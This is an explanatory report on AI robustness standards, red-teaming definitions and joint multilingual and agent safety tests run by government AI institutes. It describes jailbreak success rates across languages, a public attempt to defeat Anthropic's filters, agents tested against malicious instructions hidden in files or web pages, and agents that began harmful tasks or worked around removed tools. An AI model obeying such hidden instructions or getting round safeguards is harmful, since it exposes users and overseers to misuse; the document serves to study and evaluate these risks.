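Christian Szegedy and colleagues had found that changes too small for people to notice could make a good image classifier give the wrong label. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) recount in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that Szegedy, Ian Goodfellow and Jonathon Shlens then turned this finding into a "toy problem" with a fixed limit on how far a picture could be changed, hoping that its solution would carry over to other problems. The limit made evaluation easy because testers already knew the right labels for the new pictures. A picture that differs from a picture of a car by a few intensity levels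 can safely keep the label "car".

The rules were also precise enough for researchers to compare their defences, and well over fifty papers used roughly the same rules. But finding the worst allowed change is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. Researchers usually searched for a harmful change and counted a picture as robust if they found none. Better searches later showed that 18 proposed defences were weaker than their developers had reported.

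Suppose a classifier labels 950 of 1,000 test pictures correctly, and a search finds harmful changes for 150 of them. The reported robustness is 80%. A formal method then proves 600 pictures robust, finds harmful changes for 250 and reaches no result for the other 100. The true robustness is between 60% and 70%, so the search overstated it.

### Attackers who ignore the limit

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product whose attackers would limit themselves to changes too small to notice, and found no compelling example. People who illegally stream a boxing match can crop the picture or film a television screen to evade detection, because their viewers will put up with it. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. The measured distance between two pictures is also a poor guide to what people notice, because shifting a whole picture by one pixel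 is hard to see but usually counts as a large change.

They also tested the leading defence for images of handwritten digits, designed to withstand changes of up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they altered only the background and left the digit readable, the defence failed every time. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also caused errors, after a median of six attempts and without any knowledge of how the classifier worked.

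Many defences also increased errors on ordinary pictures. If the error rate rises from 1% to 5%, an attacker who submits ordinary pictures until one fails needs about 20 attempts on average instead of 100. Goodfellow, a co-author of the critique, disagreed with this part of it. Some rare errors are easy to find and repeat, so a developer may reasonably accept more ordinary errors to remove them. In an evaluation Goodfellow had helped write, one defence was worth its extra errors only if attackers using the tested method were present at least 7.1% of the time.

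The joint conclusion was that increasing robustness has "no clear relationship to security" unless developers know what attackers can do. Goodfellow still thought work on small input changes could be useful basic research.

### From a distance to a domain

SC 42's series *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* began with an overview (ISO/IEC, 2021). The second part (ISO/IEC, 2023) covers formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for proving that a system meets a requirement. It lists four properties that an assessor can examine.

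| Property | Question for the assessor |
|---|---|
| Stability | Does the output stay the same when the input varies over a given domain? |
| Sensitivity | How much does the output vary when the input changes? |
| Relevance | How much does each input affect the output, compared with the others? |
| Reachability | Can an AI agent reach a given set of states in its environment? |

Stability is closest to the researchers' formula, but the standard replaces the distance limit with a domain, a set of possible inputs that the developer describes by their attributes. In the standard's example, a network that correctly labels a picture as a car must keep that label for every rotation within 5 degrees. A 5-degree rotation moves a point 100 pixels from the centre by almost nine pixels, so the domain includes pictures far outside a limit of 8 intensity levels. This answers part of the 2018 criticism,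 but a proof about rotation does not cover rain or darkness unless the developer includes them in the domain too.

The standard also describes the limits of such proofs. The guarantee for the rotated car is local, meaning it does not extend to other pictures in the test set. A global guarantee covers every possible input but is harder to specify. It suits systems such as aircraft collision avoidance, where each input has a clear meaning and engineers can list its valid values. Formal methods can also be hard to apply to large networks, and an analysis may end without a result.

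The standard defines sensitivity as the extent to which the output varies, but a note below the definition describes a more sensitive network as "less likely to change its outputs when input changes are informative", which seems to be a mistake. Anyone who copies the note without the definition will get the meaning backwards.

SC 42 prepared part 2 with JTC 21, the European committee, under the Vienna Agreement. Genorma's catalogue page *Artificial intelligence (AI)* dates the last recorded step towards European adoption to January 2023. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) found in *Lost in Vagueness* that Europe had adopted only the overview. They call it a harmonised standard at one point, but it is a technical report and gives no presumption of conformity.

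### The case for a partial proof

In the introduction to part 2, ISO/IEC gives the main argument for formal methods. Statistical analysis can demonstrate that a system maintains its performance under varying conditions, but "proving it requires some form of formal analysis". If a tester tries 10,000 random changes and finds no failure, the failure rate is probably below 0.03%. That may be good enough for accidental changes, but an attacker looks for changes that cause failures. A proof shows that no such changes exist within the domain.

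This is a strong argument for a narrow system. Suppose a fixed camera checks the labels on bottles in a factory, the lighting never changes, and a guide rail keeps each bottle within 5 degrees of upright. The domain in the proof then matches the factory's conditions, and a partial proof helps the engineer more than a general promise nobody can check. But a customer who only hears that the camera is "robust" will not know about the guide rail. A more useful description would be "proved for 600 of 1,000 test pictures, for rotations of up to 5 degrees".

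SC 42's draft of the third part, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (ISO/IEC, 2025), covers statistical methods, which can explore a wider range of inputs than proofs can. It distinguishes unusual inputs within the intended domain from inputs outside it. For a program that transcribes the German spoken in Germany, speech with background noise is within the domain, while Austrian German is outside it. Developers must also test meaningful combinations of changes, such as noise together with a poor microphone.

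Under the draft, developers set their own thresholds and justify them in the documentation. If they set none at the start, they can choose one during development based on the system's baseline performance. As in the draft of EN 18286, developers can therefore choose thresholds that the system already meets.

### The Spanish version

Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), published a non-binding guide to robustness under the AI Act, based on a pilot with companies. It adopts the four properties from part 2 and repeats the passage on local guarantees almost word for word, but with some important changes.

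| | ISO/IEC 24029-2 | AESIA's guide |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Neural networks | AI systems in general, including decision trees and rule systems |
| Rotation of the car | Within 5 degrees | 5 degrees |
| Meaning of "local" | Tied to one sample input | Within the system's domain and intended purpose |
| Guarantees that do not extend to other samples | A drawback | A drawback that "can be circumvented" with more extensive tests |

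The change to the rotation may be an accident of translation, but it reduces a continuous range of angles to one angle in each direction. The claim about extensive tests matters more. More tests make an undiscovered fault less likely, but a proof about 1,000 samples covers only those samples, however carefully the developer chose them.

AESIA applies the idea to a program that separates true reports from false ones. Testers make new versions of a set of reports by randomly changing 5% of the words, which means ten changes in a 200-word report. If the replacements come from a list of 20,000 words, each report has roughly 10^59 possible versions, so testers can try only a tiny fraction. Some changes will remove a "not" or replace a name, which may change the correct label. ISO/IEC considers stability suitable for domains where the expected answer is known to be similar, and testers would have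 to read the altered reports to find out whether it is.

### What Article 15 asks for

Tamponi and colleagues show that, in computer vision alone, researchers have used "robustness" to mean accuracy on ordinary test images, performance on blurred or noisy ones, and resistance to attack. The table compares the meanings that matter most for the AI Act.

| Where the term appears | What should hold | Under which conditions |
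|---|---|---|
| Research on small changes | The label stays the same | Every change within distance ε |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2, stability | The output stays the same | Changes within a stated domain |
| ISO/IEC vocabulary | The system maintains its performance | "Any circumstances" |
| NIST's framework | The system maintains its performance | "A variety of circumstances" |
| Article 15 of the AI Act | The system is "as resilient as possible" | Errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment |

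The wording of Article 15 became less strict before the Act passed. *The Dangers of Computational Law and Cybersecurity* (2022) quotes the proposal, under which high-risk systems "shall be resilient" to errors, faults and inconsistencies. The final text, quoted in *COMPL-AI Framework* (2024), requires them to be "as resilient as possible". This is more realistic, since no system withstands every fault, but the Act sets no metric or threshold, so a provider and a regulator can easily disagree about what was possible.

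The Act also counts backup systems and safe shutdown as ways to achieve robustness. A delivery robot that stops when fog blocks its camera's view is doing what the Act's preamble recommends, but it fails the ISO/IEC definition because it has not maintained its performance. A robot that kept driving with a slightly higher error rate would do better under that definition, even though it would put pedestrians at greater risk.

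Article 15 covers both robustness and cybersecurity, and JTC 21 has placed adversarial examples (inputs designed to cause a mistake) within the scope of CEN-CENELEC's cybersecurity draft, prEN 18282, which went out for enquiry in May 2026. In Europe, researchers' robustness tests may therefore be used as evidence of cybersecurity. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal analysis, uses "robustness" for resistance to people who deliberately try to bypass a system's safeguards, but discusses other kinds of robustness separately.

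Engineers have turned the same article into quite different tests. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) lists stress tests, monitoring for changes in the data, and faults that engineers cause on purpose to see whether the system recovers. *COMPL-AI Framework* uses benchmarks that measure how consistently language models answer. None of these can replace the others, since a hospital's program might give consistent answers to reworded questions and still crash when a database goes offline.

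### A draft that changed its subject

A harmonised standard could settle which tests count. JTC 21 began work on one, prEN 18229-2, "Accuracy and robustness", on 15 May 2025, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*. ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2025), an entry in the catalogue of Serbia's standards body, records that comments on the draft closed on 6 January 2026. AESIA's guide, dated a month before comments closed, calls it the future "foundational standard" for accuracy and robustness.

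By July 2026, Portail Qualité listed prEN 18229-2 as a standard on transparency. According to DIN, JTC 21 started two new projects on 4 August, prEN 18229-4 on accuracy and prEN 18229-5 on robustness. One of DIN's pages still shows the old title of prEN 18229-2 above a summary of the transparency standard. A company that follows the Spanish guide's reference will now find a document on a different subject.

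The duties for listed high-risk uses begin on 2 December 2027, 16 months after the new robustness project started. The quality management standard, EN 18286, took about 21 months from project approval to adoption. At that pace the robustness standard would be ready in May 2028. JTC 21 could finish sooner by reusing parts of the earlier draft, but providers would be unwise to count on it.

The content will be difficult to agree on too. Tamponi and colleagues argue that a provider has to decide which aspect of performance should remain stable and which changes the system must withstand. They compare two studies that used the same broad type of neural network to detect disease. In one, researchers tested a system for detecting kidney cancer in tissue images against six kinds of deliberate attack. In the other, researchers trained a tuberculosis detection system on chest X-rays from a Chinese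 hospital and tested it on American ones as well. Doing well on either test would be little evidence that a system could withstand the other risk.

They propose a general standard with more detailed standards for each field, and a shared collection of test methods that providers can add to. The Commission's request already calls for a range of technical options, but the JRC wanted a small number of requirements for all sectors, with additions only where necessary. A standard for every field would probably take many years, given how long the general one is taking. The shared collection seems more practical, provided someone removes methods that no longer work, since better searches have defeated many defences.

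### Sentences and agents

The researchers' formula works for pictures because a tiny change to the pixels almost never turns a car into something else. In text, changing one letter can reverse the meaning, as with "The patient is now responding" and "The patient is not responding", while two sentences with the same meaning may share hardly any words. For programs that sort texts into categories, researchers have measured distance by the number of words replaced. That can work for a spam filter, since most replacements don't stop a message from being an advertisement.

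A language model may also give different answers to the same question, as Bisconti and Galisai point out. Suppose it answers "yes" to a medical question 90% of the time and "no" 10% of the time. Two runs will agree only 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), so the model fails the formula even if nobody changes the input. Bisconti and Galisai suggest checking whether measured properties, such as the share of correct answers, remain stable under controlled changes to the prompt. This test is sensible but statistical, so it does not provide the proof that made the original attractive.

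Part 2 of the ISO/IEC series does not exclude language models. It defines the transformer, the type of neural network behind most of them, and ISO/IEC maintains that formal methods apply to all types of neural network. Part 2 also notes that the number of valid English sentences is infinite and suggests limiting their length. A length limit makes the domain finite, but the developer still has to decide which sentences should receive the same answer. Tamponi and colleagues concluded in November 2025 that existing and planned robustness standards largely did not cover generative and general-purpose models.

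Some newer tests deliberately change the meaning of a text. MedFuzz, for example, adds misleading details about a patient to a medical question. The correct diagnosis should stay the same, but the question may become so much longer that a distance limit would exclude it. Someone with medical knowledge has to check that the added details are irrelevant to the diagnosis.

An agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions, reads web pages and emails written by strangers. An attacker can write a whole page of instructions for it, so there is no original page to compare with the attacker's version. Gilmer and colleagues described this situation in 2018 using the example of email spam, which senders write from scratch. The small-change test offers almost no evidence of robustness under Article 15, which *Regulating AI Agents* takes to mean that the deployed system keeps working as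 intended despite such attacks.

Reachability is a better fit, because it concerns the states an agent can bring about. An engineer might try to prove that a warehouse robot can never enter an area where people work. The proof requires a model of the warehouse, and nobody has a comparable model of the open web. For an office agent, the engineer could instead block every route for sending files outside the company and prove that the block works whatever the language model produces. But that proof would cover only the software around the model, and an attacker could still trick the agent into sending a confidential file to the wrong colleague.

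## Red teaming: a military and security exercise becomes a required AI test

A formal proof covers only failures that an engineer has described in advance. To look for others, AI developers and governments use red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail. The practice comes from military planning and computer security. Since 2023 it has appeared in a US executive order, American and Japanese government guidance, a European code and two ISO/IEC projects. These texts differ on what a red team does.

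### War games and break-ins

In a military exercise, the red team plays the enemy. It tries to defeat a particular plan the way a particular opponent would, and it should not answer to the people who wrote the plan. If the plan fails, the planners are supposed to change it.

In Millennium Challenge 2002, a large US military exercise, the retired Marine general Paul Van Riper led the red team, which played the enemy, and sank much of the American fleet in simulation. Thousands of troops were waiting to test other parts of the plan, so the organisers refloated the ships and restricted what Van Riper's side could do. The exercise then ended in an American victory that revealed little about the weakness he had found.

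Computer security adopted the same arrangement. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, an American policy group, notes that most traditional definitions of red teaming centre on imitating an adversary's attacks on an organisation's security. A bank, for example, might hire a team to spend a month imitating a criminal gang that wants to reach its payment system, while the bank's own security staff try to notice and stop the team. Afterwards the bank receives a list of faults to fix. If the team fails, the bank has clear but limited evidence that this kind of gang could not reach the payment system in a month.

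*Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), which draws on interviews and earlier research, identifies a second source for public red teaming of generative AI. Technology companies had already enlisted ordinary users to help check their systems, in areas such as hacking and content moderation. A user who reports an offensive answer is not imitating an opponent, which helps explain why the opponent becomes less prominent in some later definitions.

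### How the definition changed

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, printed in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), defined AI red-teaming as a "structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". Under this definition, dedicated teams using adversarial methods "most often" do the testing, and developers often take part. The order therefore did not require testers to act as opponents or to be independent of the developers. Its examples of flaws included discriminatory outputs and unforeseen behaviour, which can occur without an attacker.

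Widening the term "red teaming" made sense because a team that only imitates criminals could miss serious faults, such as a chatbot giving a well-meaning patient the wrong dose. But a team that imitates nobody in particular has no obvious way to tell when it has searched enough.

In July 2024 NIST published a shorter definition of red teaming in its generative AI profile, AI 600-1. The definition kept the controlled environment and the collaboration with developers, added inaccurate outputs, and dropped the references to adversarial methods and misuse. The profile lists red teaming under "structured public feedback", with focus groups, surveys and field tests. A second description, a page later, is closer to the security tradition because it includes stress-testing safeguards. It ends with a closing quotation mark but has no opening one, so readers can't tell where the quotation began.

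In its *Response to NIST RFI* (2024), the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, had asked NIST to define and distinguish types of AI red-teaming. NIST's profile distinguishes four types by who takes part: the general public, experts, a mixture of the two, or people and AI working together. These categories help a company recruit a team, but a reader of the results can't use them to work out whom the team was imitating or how much of the system it could access.

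The Japan AI Safety Institute restored much of the older exercise in a guide published in September 2024 and revised in March 2025. *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) lists NIST's profile among its references but defines red teaming as checking an organisation's countermeasures "in terms of how attackers attack AI systems". Whoever plans the attacks must be independent of the manager in charge of developing the system. The team examines the whole system, including the software around the language model, and reports whether the operators noticed a successful attack. The manager then draws up an improvement plan for senior management to approve, and the organisation later checks that the fixes worked.

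The red team's independence is limited because the same manager also allocates the budget and writes the final report. A manager with a release date to meet could fund only a short exercise and understate its findings without interfering in the attacks.

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), the EU's voluntary code for the most advanced models, treats red teaming as one of several ways to evaluate a model. According to a summary on Kris Yotam's wiki, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the code requires companies to bring in independent outside evaluators unless a model is "similarly safe" to one that has already passed. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, points out that the code also uses "red teaming" in its older sense, for testing a company's network and physical security. A company that reports "frequent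 red-teaming" under the code may therefore be referring to tests of its physical security.

ISO/IEC 42119-7, *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7: Red teaming*, will be a technical specification, which ranks below a full international standard. ISS's *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7* records that SC 42 registered the project on 15 April 2025, and DIN's project page still listed it as an approved work item in August 2026. The project's scope is guidance on planning, conducting and reporting red teaming for all types of AI systems. The scope does not mention independence or repairs, but the finished text may add requirements on them.

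| Text | Independence | Opponent | Scope | Duty to fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional security exercise | Team separate from the defenders | A particular adversary | An organisation's security | Owner expected to respond |
| Executive Order 14110 | Not required | Usual, not required | Flaws of any kind in an AI system | Report results and any measures taken |
| NIST AI 600-1 | Not required | None in the definition | Inaccurate, harmful or discriminatory outputs | None; results can inform decisions |
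| Japan's guide | Attack planner independent of the development manager | People who want to abuse or destroy AI systems | The whole AI system | Improvement plan and follow-up |
| EU Code of Practice | Outside evaluators, with an exemption | Depends on the risk | Systemic risks of the most advanced models | Provider must judge the remaining risk acceptable |
| ISO/IEC 42119-7, scope only | Not mentioned | "Attack vectors", no named opponent | All types of AI systems | Document and report findings |

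Japan's guide keeps the most of the original exercise, but it is voluntary. The American order had legal force, but it only required companies to report the measures they had taken, not to fix anything.

### What the American order required

The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to require developers of the largest models, defined by a computing threshold, to report their red-team results. NIST had 270 days to write the guidelines for the tests. For the six months between those deadlines, the Federal Register text required companies to include the results of "any red-team testing that the company has conducted" on four dangers: biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence events, and models that copy themselves.

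Under a literal reading, a company that had tested for none of these had nothing to report. The list also omitted discriminatory outputs, which were part of the definition. Only the item on biological weapons specified an opponent, "non-state actors". This made it the easiest to turn into a test, because a tester can ask what a small group without a state laboratory could do with the model's help.

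The order also referred to a model's "performance" in red-team testing and to measures that would improve it. The word suits a test with fixed questions, but a red team chooses each attempt based on the result of the last, so two teams in effect give different tests. Suppose a team finds 40 requests that produce harmful answers and the developer blocks those 40. If the team repeats them, the model's performance improves from 0 to 100%, although a 41st request may still produce a harmful answer.

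President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Executive Order 14409 of 2026 sets up a voluntary framework, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* warns participating companies to expect more probing questions about their red-teaming results. According to The Record's *White House unveils pared-back AI executive order*, an earlier version allowed 90 days for government testing, companies reportedly pressed for 14, and the White House settled on 30. Thirty days may be long enough for some tests, but the number was reached by bargaining rather than by estimating how long it takes to find a fault.

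### Common practice as a reason

A second ISO/IEC project, 42119-8, covers the assessment of systems that take and produce text, such as chatbots. InDiplomacy (2026) reports that Singapore proposed it, and ISO records that a working group has prepared a draft. The proposal, which the British standards body BSI has posted as *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*, limits red teaming to what testers can do by writing prompts, on the grounds that this is the main way governments and industry do red teaming today. It cites Japan's guide and the AI safety institutes' joint tests as examples of good practice.

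The Japanese guide calls for testing the whole system, but the proposal names the guide without adopting that part of its method. Companies began by testing with prompts partly because anyone can write one. If the draft keeps this scope, that practice will become the specification because it was common. The proposers can fairly answer that a narrow document is easier to finish and that part 7 is there to cover the rest. A buyer who sees only "red-teamed to ISO/IEC 42119-8" will need to know that the testing is split between the two parts.

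The proposal is meant to produce consistent, reproducible assessments with comparable results, but it will not set technical quantities such as a minimum number of prompts. This is sensible because a thousand prompts based on one idea can explore less than ten prompts based on different ideas. But results will be comparable only if testers have to describe their effort in some other way.

### What studies of practice have found

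In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Michael Feffer and colleagues examined how well the term "red teaming" matched what testers did. They collected public cases of AI red teaming, mostly from companies, and surveyed the research literature. They asked of both what the testers meant by red teaming and by success, which version of a model they tested, who the testers were and what resources they had, and what happened to the results.

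The answers differed on every point, and the purpose was often vague. Some exercises led to published findings and changes to the model, but for others, outsiders could not tell what had followed. Feffer and colleagues concluded that red teaming is useful as a broad label for attempts to find and reduce harm, but that presenting it as a remedy for every risk comes close to "security theater". They proposed a bank of questions for teams to answer before and after an exercise. They acknowledge that companies may do more in private than they disclose, so the study is better evidence of what outsiders can learn than of how carefully companies test. NIST listed the study among the references of its profile six months later, but its own definition leaves most of those questions open.

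More recent evidence suggests that testing conditions still vary. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes one developer's arrangements with outside testers. Each tester chose its own methods, spent a different amount of time and received its own quota of requests. Separate quotas make sense because an automated test needs far more requests than an expert probing one subject. However, the developer's staff rated how severe the findings were, so the testers' independence did not extend to the judgment that mattered most for release.

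None of this measures how much a result would change if a stronger team tested the same model or the same team had another month. To find out, someone would have to give several teams the same model, vary their time and access, and record which faults each team found.

### A search that finds nothing

Carnegie Mellon University's *Supporting NIST's Development of Guidelines on Red-teaming for Generative AI* (2024) quotes the US government's aim of "extensive red-team testing to ensure safety" before release. The executive order defined red teaming as a search for flaws. Using it to ensure safety requires inferring that a system is safe because the team found no flaws, and that inference holds only if the team would probably have found a flaw that was there.

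Red teams that differ widely in ability can all report that "red teaming found no serious faults", but the report is stronger evidence when the team was more likely to find a fault. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has a certain serious fault. If a team that would find the fault 90% of the time finds nothing, the probability of the fault falls to about 9% (0.05 ÷ 0.55). If the team would find it only 20% of the time, the probability falls to about 44% (0.40 ÷ 0.90). If the fault lies in chemistry and nobody on the team can recognise a dangerous chemical answer, the probability stays at 50% however long the team works.

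*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) is a more informative report. It describes Anthropic's test of filters meant to stop a model from answering dangerous questions. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for a single method that would get answers to all ten forbidden questions, and none succeeded. The paper states the target, the definition of success and the effort, so readers can judge how strongly the result supports the filters. Anthropic then opened a revised version to the public for a week in February 2025. In about 3,700 hours of attempts by 339 people, one person found a method that worked on every question. A clean result for one version is therefore weak evidence about the next, though the trial can't show whether the larger number of people affected the outcome, because the versions also differed.

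Many red teamers would reply that they never offered to certify anything. Their job is to find faults, and a team that finds a serious one in an afternoon has succeeded even if it looked at only a hundredth of the system. The definitions support them. The Japanese guide describes the purpose as finding vulnerabilities and then reducing them, and BSI's posted proposal contrasts red teaming with benchmarking, which scores a system against a target fixed in advance. NIST wants red-team results to be analysed further before an organisation uses them in its decisions.

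The reply is right about the exercise, but it does not help an official who has to approve a release. Once the developer has fixed the reported faults, only a list of things the team did not find remains. The official can count that list as evidence if the report also states the team's skills, hours and access, and which subjects it did not test, but will be tempted to do so even without those details.

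Software testers can estimate the missing detection rate by planting known faults and counting how many a team finds. If a developer plants 20 and the team finds 14, its detection rate for faults of that kind is about 70%, though with so few faults the true rate could be from roughly 46% to 88%. Planted faults may also be easier to find than real ones, because someone had to think of them first.

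## Joint testing: one test run by several institutes and in several languages

Unlike a red-team exercise, a benchmark has fixed questions and a fixed scoring rule, so it should be easier to pass from one tester to another. An international network of government AI institutes tried this in 2024 and 2025, and kept the kind of record that exists for few other transfers of AI criteria. Its members ran the same tests on the same models, translated some of the tests into other languages and recorded where the results differed.

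| | Pilot, 2024 | Multilingual exercise, 2025 | Agent exercise, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutes | US, UK and Singapore | Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and UK | The same nine |
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | Two unnamed models for fraud and data leaks, two for cybersecurity |
| Languages | English, plus one benchmark in 14 languages | 10 | 9, for fraud and data leaks |
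| Material | Three public benchmarks | Up to 699 prompts per language, with over 6,000 new translations | 156 tasks per language on fraud and leaks, 119 cybersecurity tasks |
| Scoring | Comparison with reference answers | One automated grader, and people | Two automated graders and people; success rates for cybersecurity |

The institutes make modest claims for their results, so the exercises are better evidence about testing than about the models. In *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes calls the pilot a proof of concept and says that two of its benchmarks were probably too easy to tell good models apart. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, call their multilingual findings indicative because they used two models, a single run per language and few human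 graders. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, also emphasize method over results.

### One maths test, three scores

In the pilot, all three institutes tested Llama 3.1 on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade school word problems. Each showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean teams used the same eight. Their scores still differed by more than five percentage points.

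The teams exchanged code and logs and found two reasons their scores differed. Their programs extracted the final answer from the model's text in different ways and allowed the model different amounts of text for its reasoning. After the corrections, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the American 96.4% and the British 94.8%. Singapore had first marked about ten answers in every hundred wrong, and about six of those were due to faults in the test.

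The teams deliberately wrote different prompts for SQuAD2.0, a reading benchmark. Its F1 score combines how much of the model's answer is correct with how much of the correct answer the model included.

| Institute | Prompt | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| UK | Basic instructions, no examples | 73.3 |
| Singapore | Basic instructions, four examples | 77.5 |
| US | Detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning, no examples | 82.7 |

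None of these scores is a mistake, but a regulator with a pass mark of 80 would have approved the model on the American result and rejected it on the other two. The network concluded that how much work to put into a prompt depends on the purpose of the test. Someone who wants to know whether a model could help a criminal should look for the prompt that gets the best performance from it, while a company buying a customer service system should use prompts like those its customers will write. If a standards body copies a threshold without the prompt, the next tester has to decide which kind of prompt to use.

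### What a score in another language measures

The multilingual exercise tested safeguards with prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its instructions or restrictions). On average across the languages, human graders found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Scores were usually slightly higher in English than in the other languages, which stayed within about 10 to 15 points of it.

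The gap was widest for jailbreaking. In Japan's own runs, attacks on one model succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. The Korean team examined 127 attacks that had worked only in Korean or only in English because the model answered differently in the two languages. Of these, 98 had worked in Korean. But on privacy, English results were 8 points below those of the best other language for one model and 14 points below for the other.

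It is less clear what some of these scores measure. One model answered more than 75% of the Telugu prompts in English. For Cantonese, which neither model officially supported, one model answered half the prompts entirely in English and 42% in Mandarin. That model's Cantonese score therefore mostly reflects how safely it writes in English and Mandarin.

A model can also pass because it misunderstands the prompt. In one French test, the model had instructions to avoid technical subjects such as space travel, and the user then asked it to decode a sentence about the first crewed Moon landing. The model complied but wrongly decoded the sentence as a question about the world's largest country. The answer counted as acceptable. Canada's team saw something similar in Farsi, where agents often started a harmful task but failed to operate the software needed to finish it. The team expects the models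 to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language.

### A poem that is out of copyright

An accurately translated prompt can still test something different from the original. One of the intellectual property prompts concerned T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. Canada's institute translated the prompts into Cantonese as written in Hong Kong, but judged the answers by the law and culture that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. Eliot died in 1965, and the Canadian copyright in the poem expired on 1 January 2016, so the poem was no longer protected under the law used to judge the answers.

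A model that gives a reader in Canada the full poem therefore infringes no copyright there. In Britain, where copyright lasts for 70 years after an author's death, the poem is protected until the end of 2035. So a prompt that tests whether a model respects copyright in Britain tests whether it refuses harmless requests in Canada. If the Canadian grader keeps the original answer key, a model that correctly provides the poem scores lower than one that refuses.

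A single word can have a similar effect. An English prompt asked a model to "forge" handwriting, while the Malay version used *menyalin*, a more neutral word for copying. If the model complies more often in Malay, its safeguards may be weaker in that language, or the Malay request may be more innocent.

Vij and colleagues recommend adapting prompts to each culture, though they expect exact equivalence to remain difficult even then. For the Hindi tasks in the agent exercise, Singapore's team replaced M-Pesa, a Kenyan mobile payment service, with Airtel Money. It also replaced some references to international bank account numbers with references to UPI, India's payment system. These changes made the tasks more realistic, but they also meant that the Hindi and English versions differed in more than language.

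It would help to attach a purpose to each prompt, such as "a request for the full text of a work still in copyright where the user lives". A local team could then choose a suitable poem, and anyone comparing countries could see what was meant to stay the same.

### Graders that agree and still miss half

People cannot read every answer in a large test, so testers often use another language model as an automated grader. In the multilingual exercise, the automated grader and the human graders disagreed on 18.9% of Japanese answers, 15.0% of Telugu and 10.6% of Mandarin. The rates were between 6% and 9% for Farsi, French and Korean, and 5% or below for the other four languages. The French team's chapter reports 3% disagreement on whether answers were acceptable and about 8% on whether they were refusals, so the rate depends on what the graders are judging as well as the language.

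A grader can be poor even when its rate of disagreement is low. The Japanese team published its counts for 400 answers from each model, so readers can check for this.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable answers, according to people | 81 | 30 |
| Unacceptable answers that the automated grader caught | 41 | 11 |
| Agreement on whether answers were acceptable | 90% | 95% |
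| Share of acceptable answers, according to people | 80% | 93% |
| Share of acceptable answers, according to the grader | 90% | 97% |

The grader agreed with people more often on the second model, but it caught only 37% of that model's unacceptable answers, compared with 51% of the first model's. Most answers were acceptable, so a grader could reach high agreement by approving nearly everything. This grader never flagged an acceptable answer in either set, so it is useful for finding some bad answers quickly, but it misses too many to be a good basis for declaring a model safe.

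Many of the harmful answers that the automated grader missed began with a warning and then gave the harmful information. When a user asked about running a DNA test on a named person's hair, the model advised consulting a lawyer but explained what the test required. The automated grader accepted this answer because of the warning, while the human grader rejected it because the detail seemed to encourage the test.

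Human judgments were also an imperfect standard. Four Korean reviewers often disagreed with one another, and some changed their minds on a second reading. The Cantonese grader accepted an answer that explained how to make fake videos of a public figure because the shared rules allowed it with a disclaimer, but found the rule questionable. The human graders could also see the automated verdicts, which may have increased agreement between human and automated grading.

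In the agent exercise, the institutes kept the automated graders' verdicts off the main grading sheet. Disagreement with the human graders rose to 15–36% for one automated grader and 23–41% for the other, depending on the language. Hiding the verdicts may explain part of the increase, but the models and tasks were also different, and the human graders now had to judge a whole series of actions. For example, some agents started on a harmful request and then paused to ask a question. People usually failed them because they had started, but the automated graders sometimes passed them because they hadn't finished. The automated graders were generally more lenient than people, except in Mandarin, where both were stricter.

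### What agents' scores depend on

In the tests for fraud and data leaks, an agent could pass by refusing a harmful task, by ignoring malicious instructions hidden in a file or web page, or by completing a harmless task safely. The average pass rate across languages was about 46% for one model and 23% for the other. France's team pointed out that these averages are hard to interpret because a pass means something different in each kind of task. An agent that refused everything would pass every openly harmful task and fail every harmless one.

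The sample was also small. With 156 tasks and a pass rate of 46%, the margin of error is about 8 points either way, so many of the gaps between languages could be due to chance. The report also gives two figures for the better model's English pass rate, 57% in one chapter and 60% in another.

In the cybersecurity part, Britain's institute, the EU's AI Office and Australia looked more closely at test settings. They tested two open models on 40 tasks from the Cybench benchmark and 79 from another, Intercode. In each task, the agent had to break into a system or solve a puzzle to find a hidden string of text. The teams then changed one setting at a time.

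| Setting | Change | Effect on success |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature, which controls randomness | From 0.55 to 1.15 | Fell for one model at higher values, little change for the other |
| Limit on tokens, the units of text a model processes | From 2.5 to 5 million | Almost none |
| Number of attempts | Up to 10 | Uncertainty fell over the first five, then levelled off |
| Prompt | Extra instructions on reasoning, or a worked example | No significant effect |
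| Tools | No direct access to Python, or none to Bash | No significant effect; the agents found workarounds |

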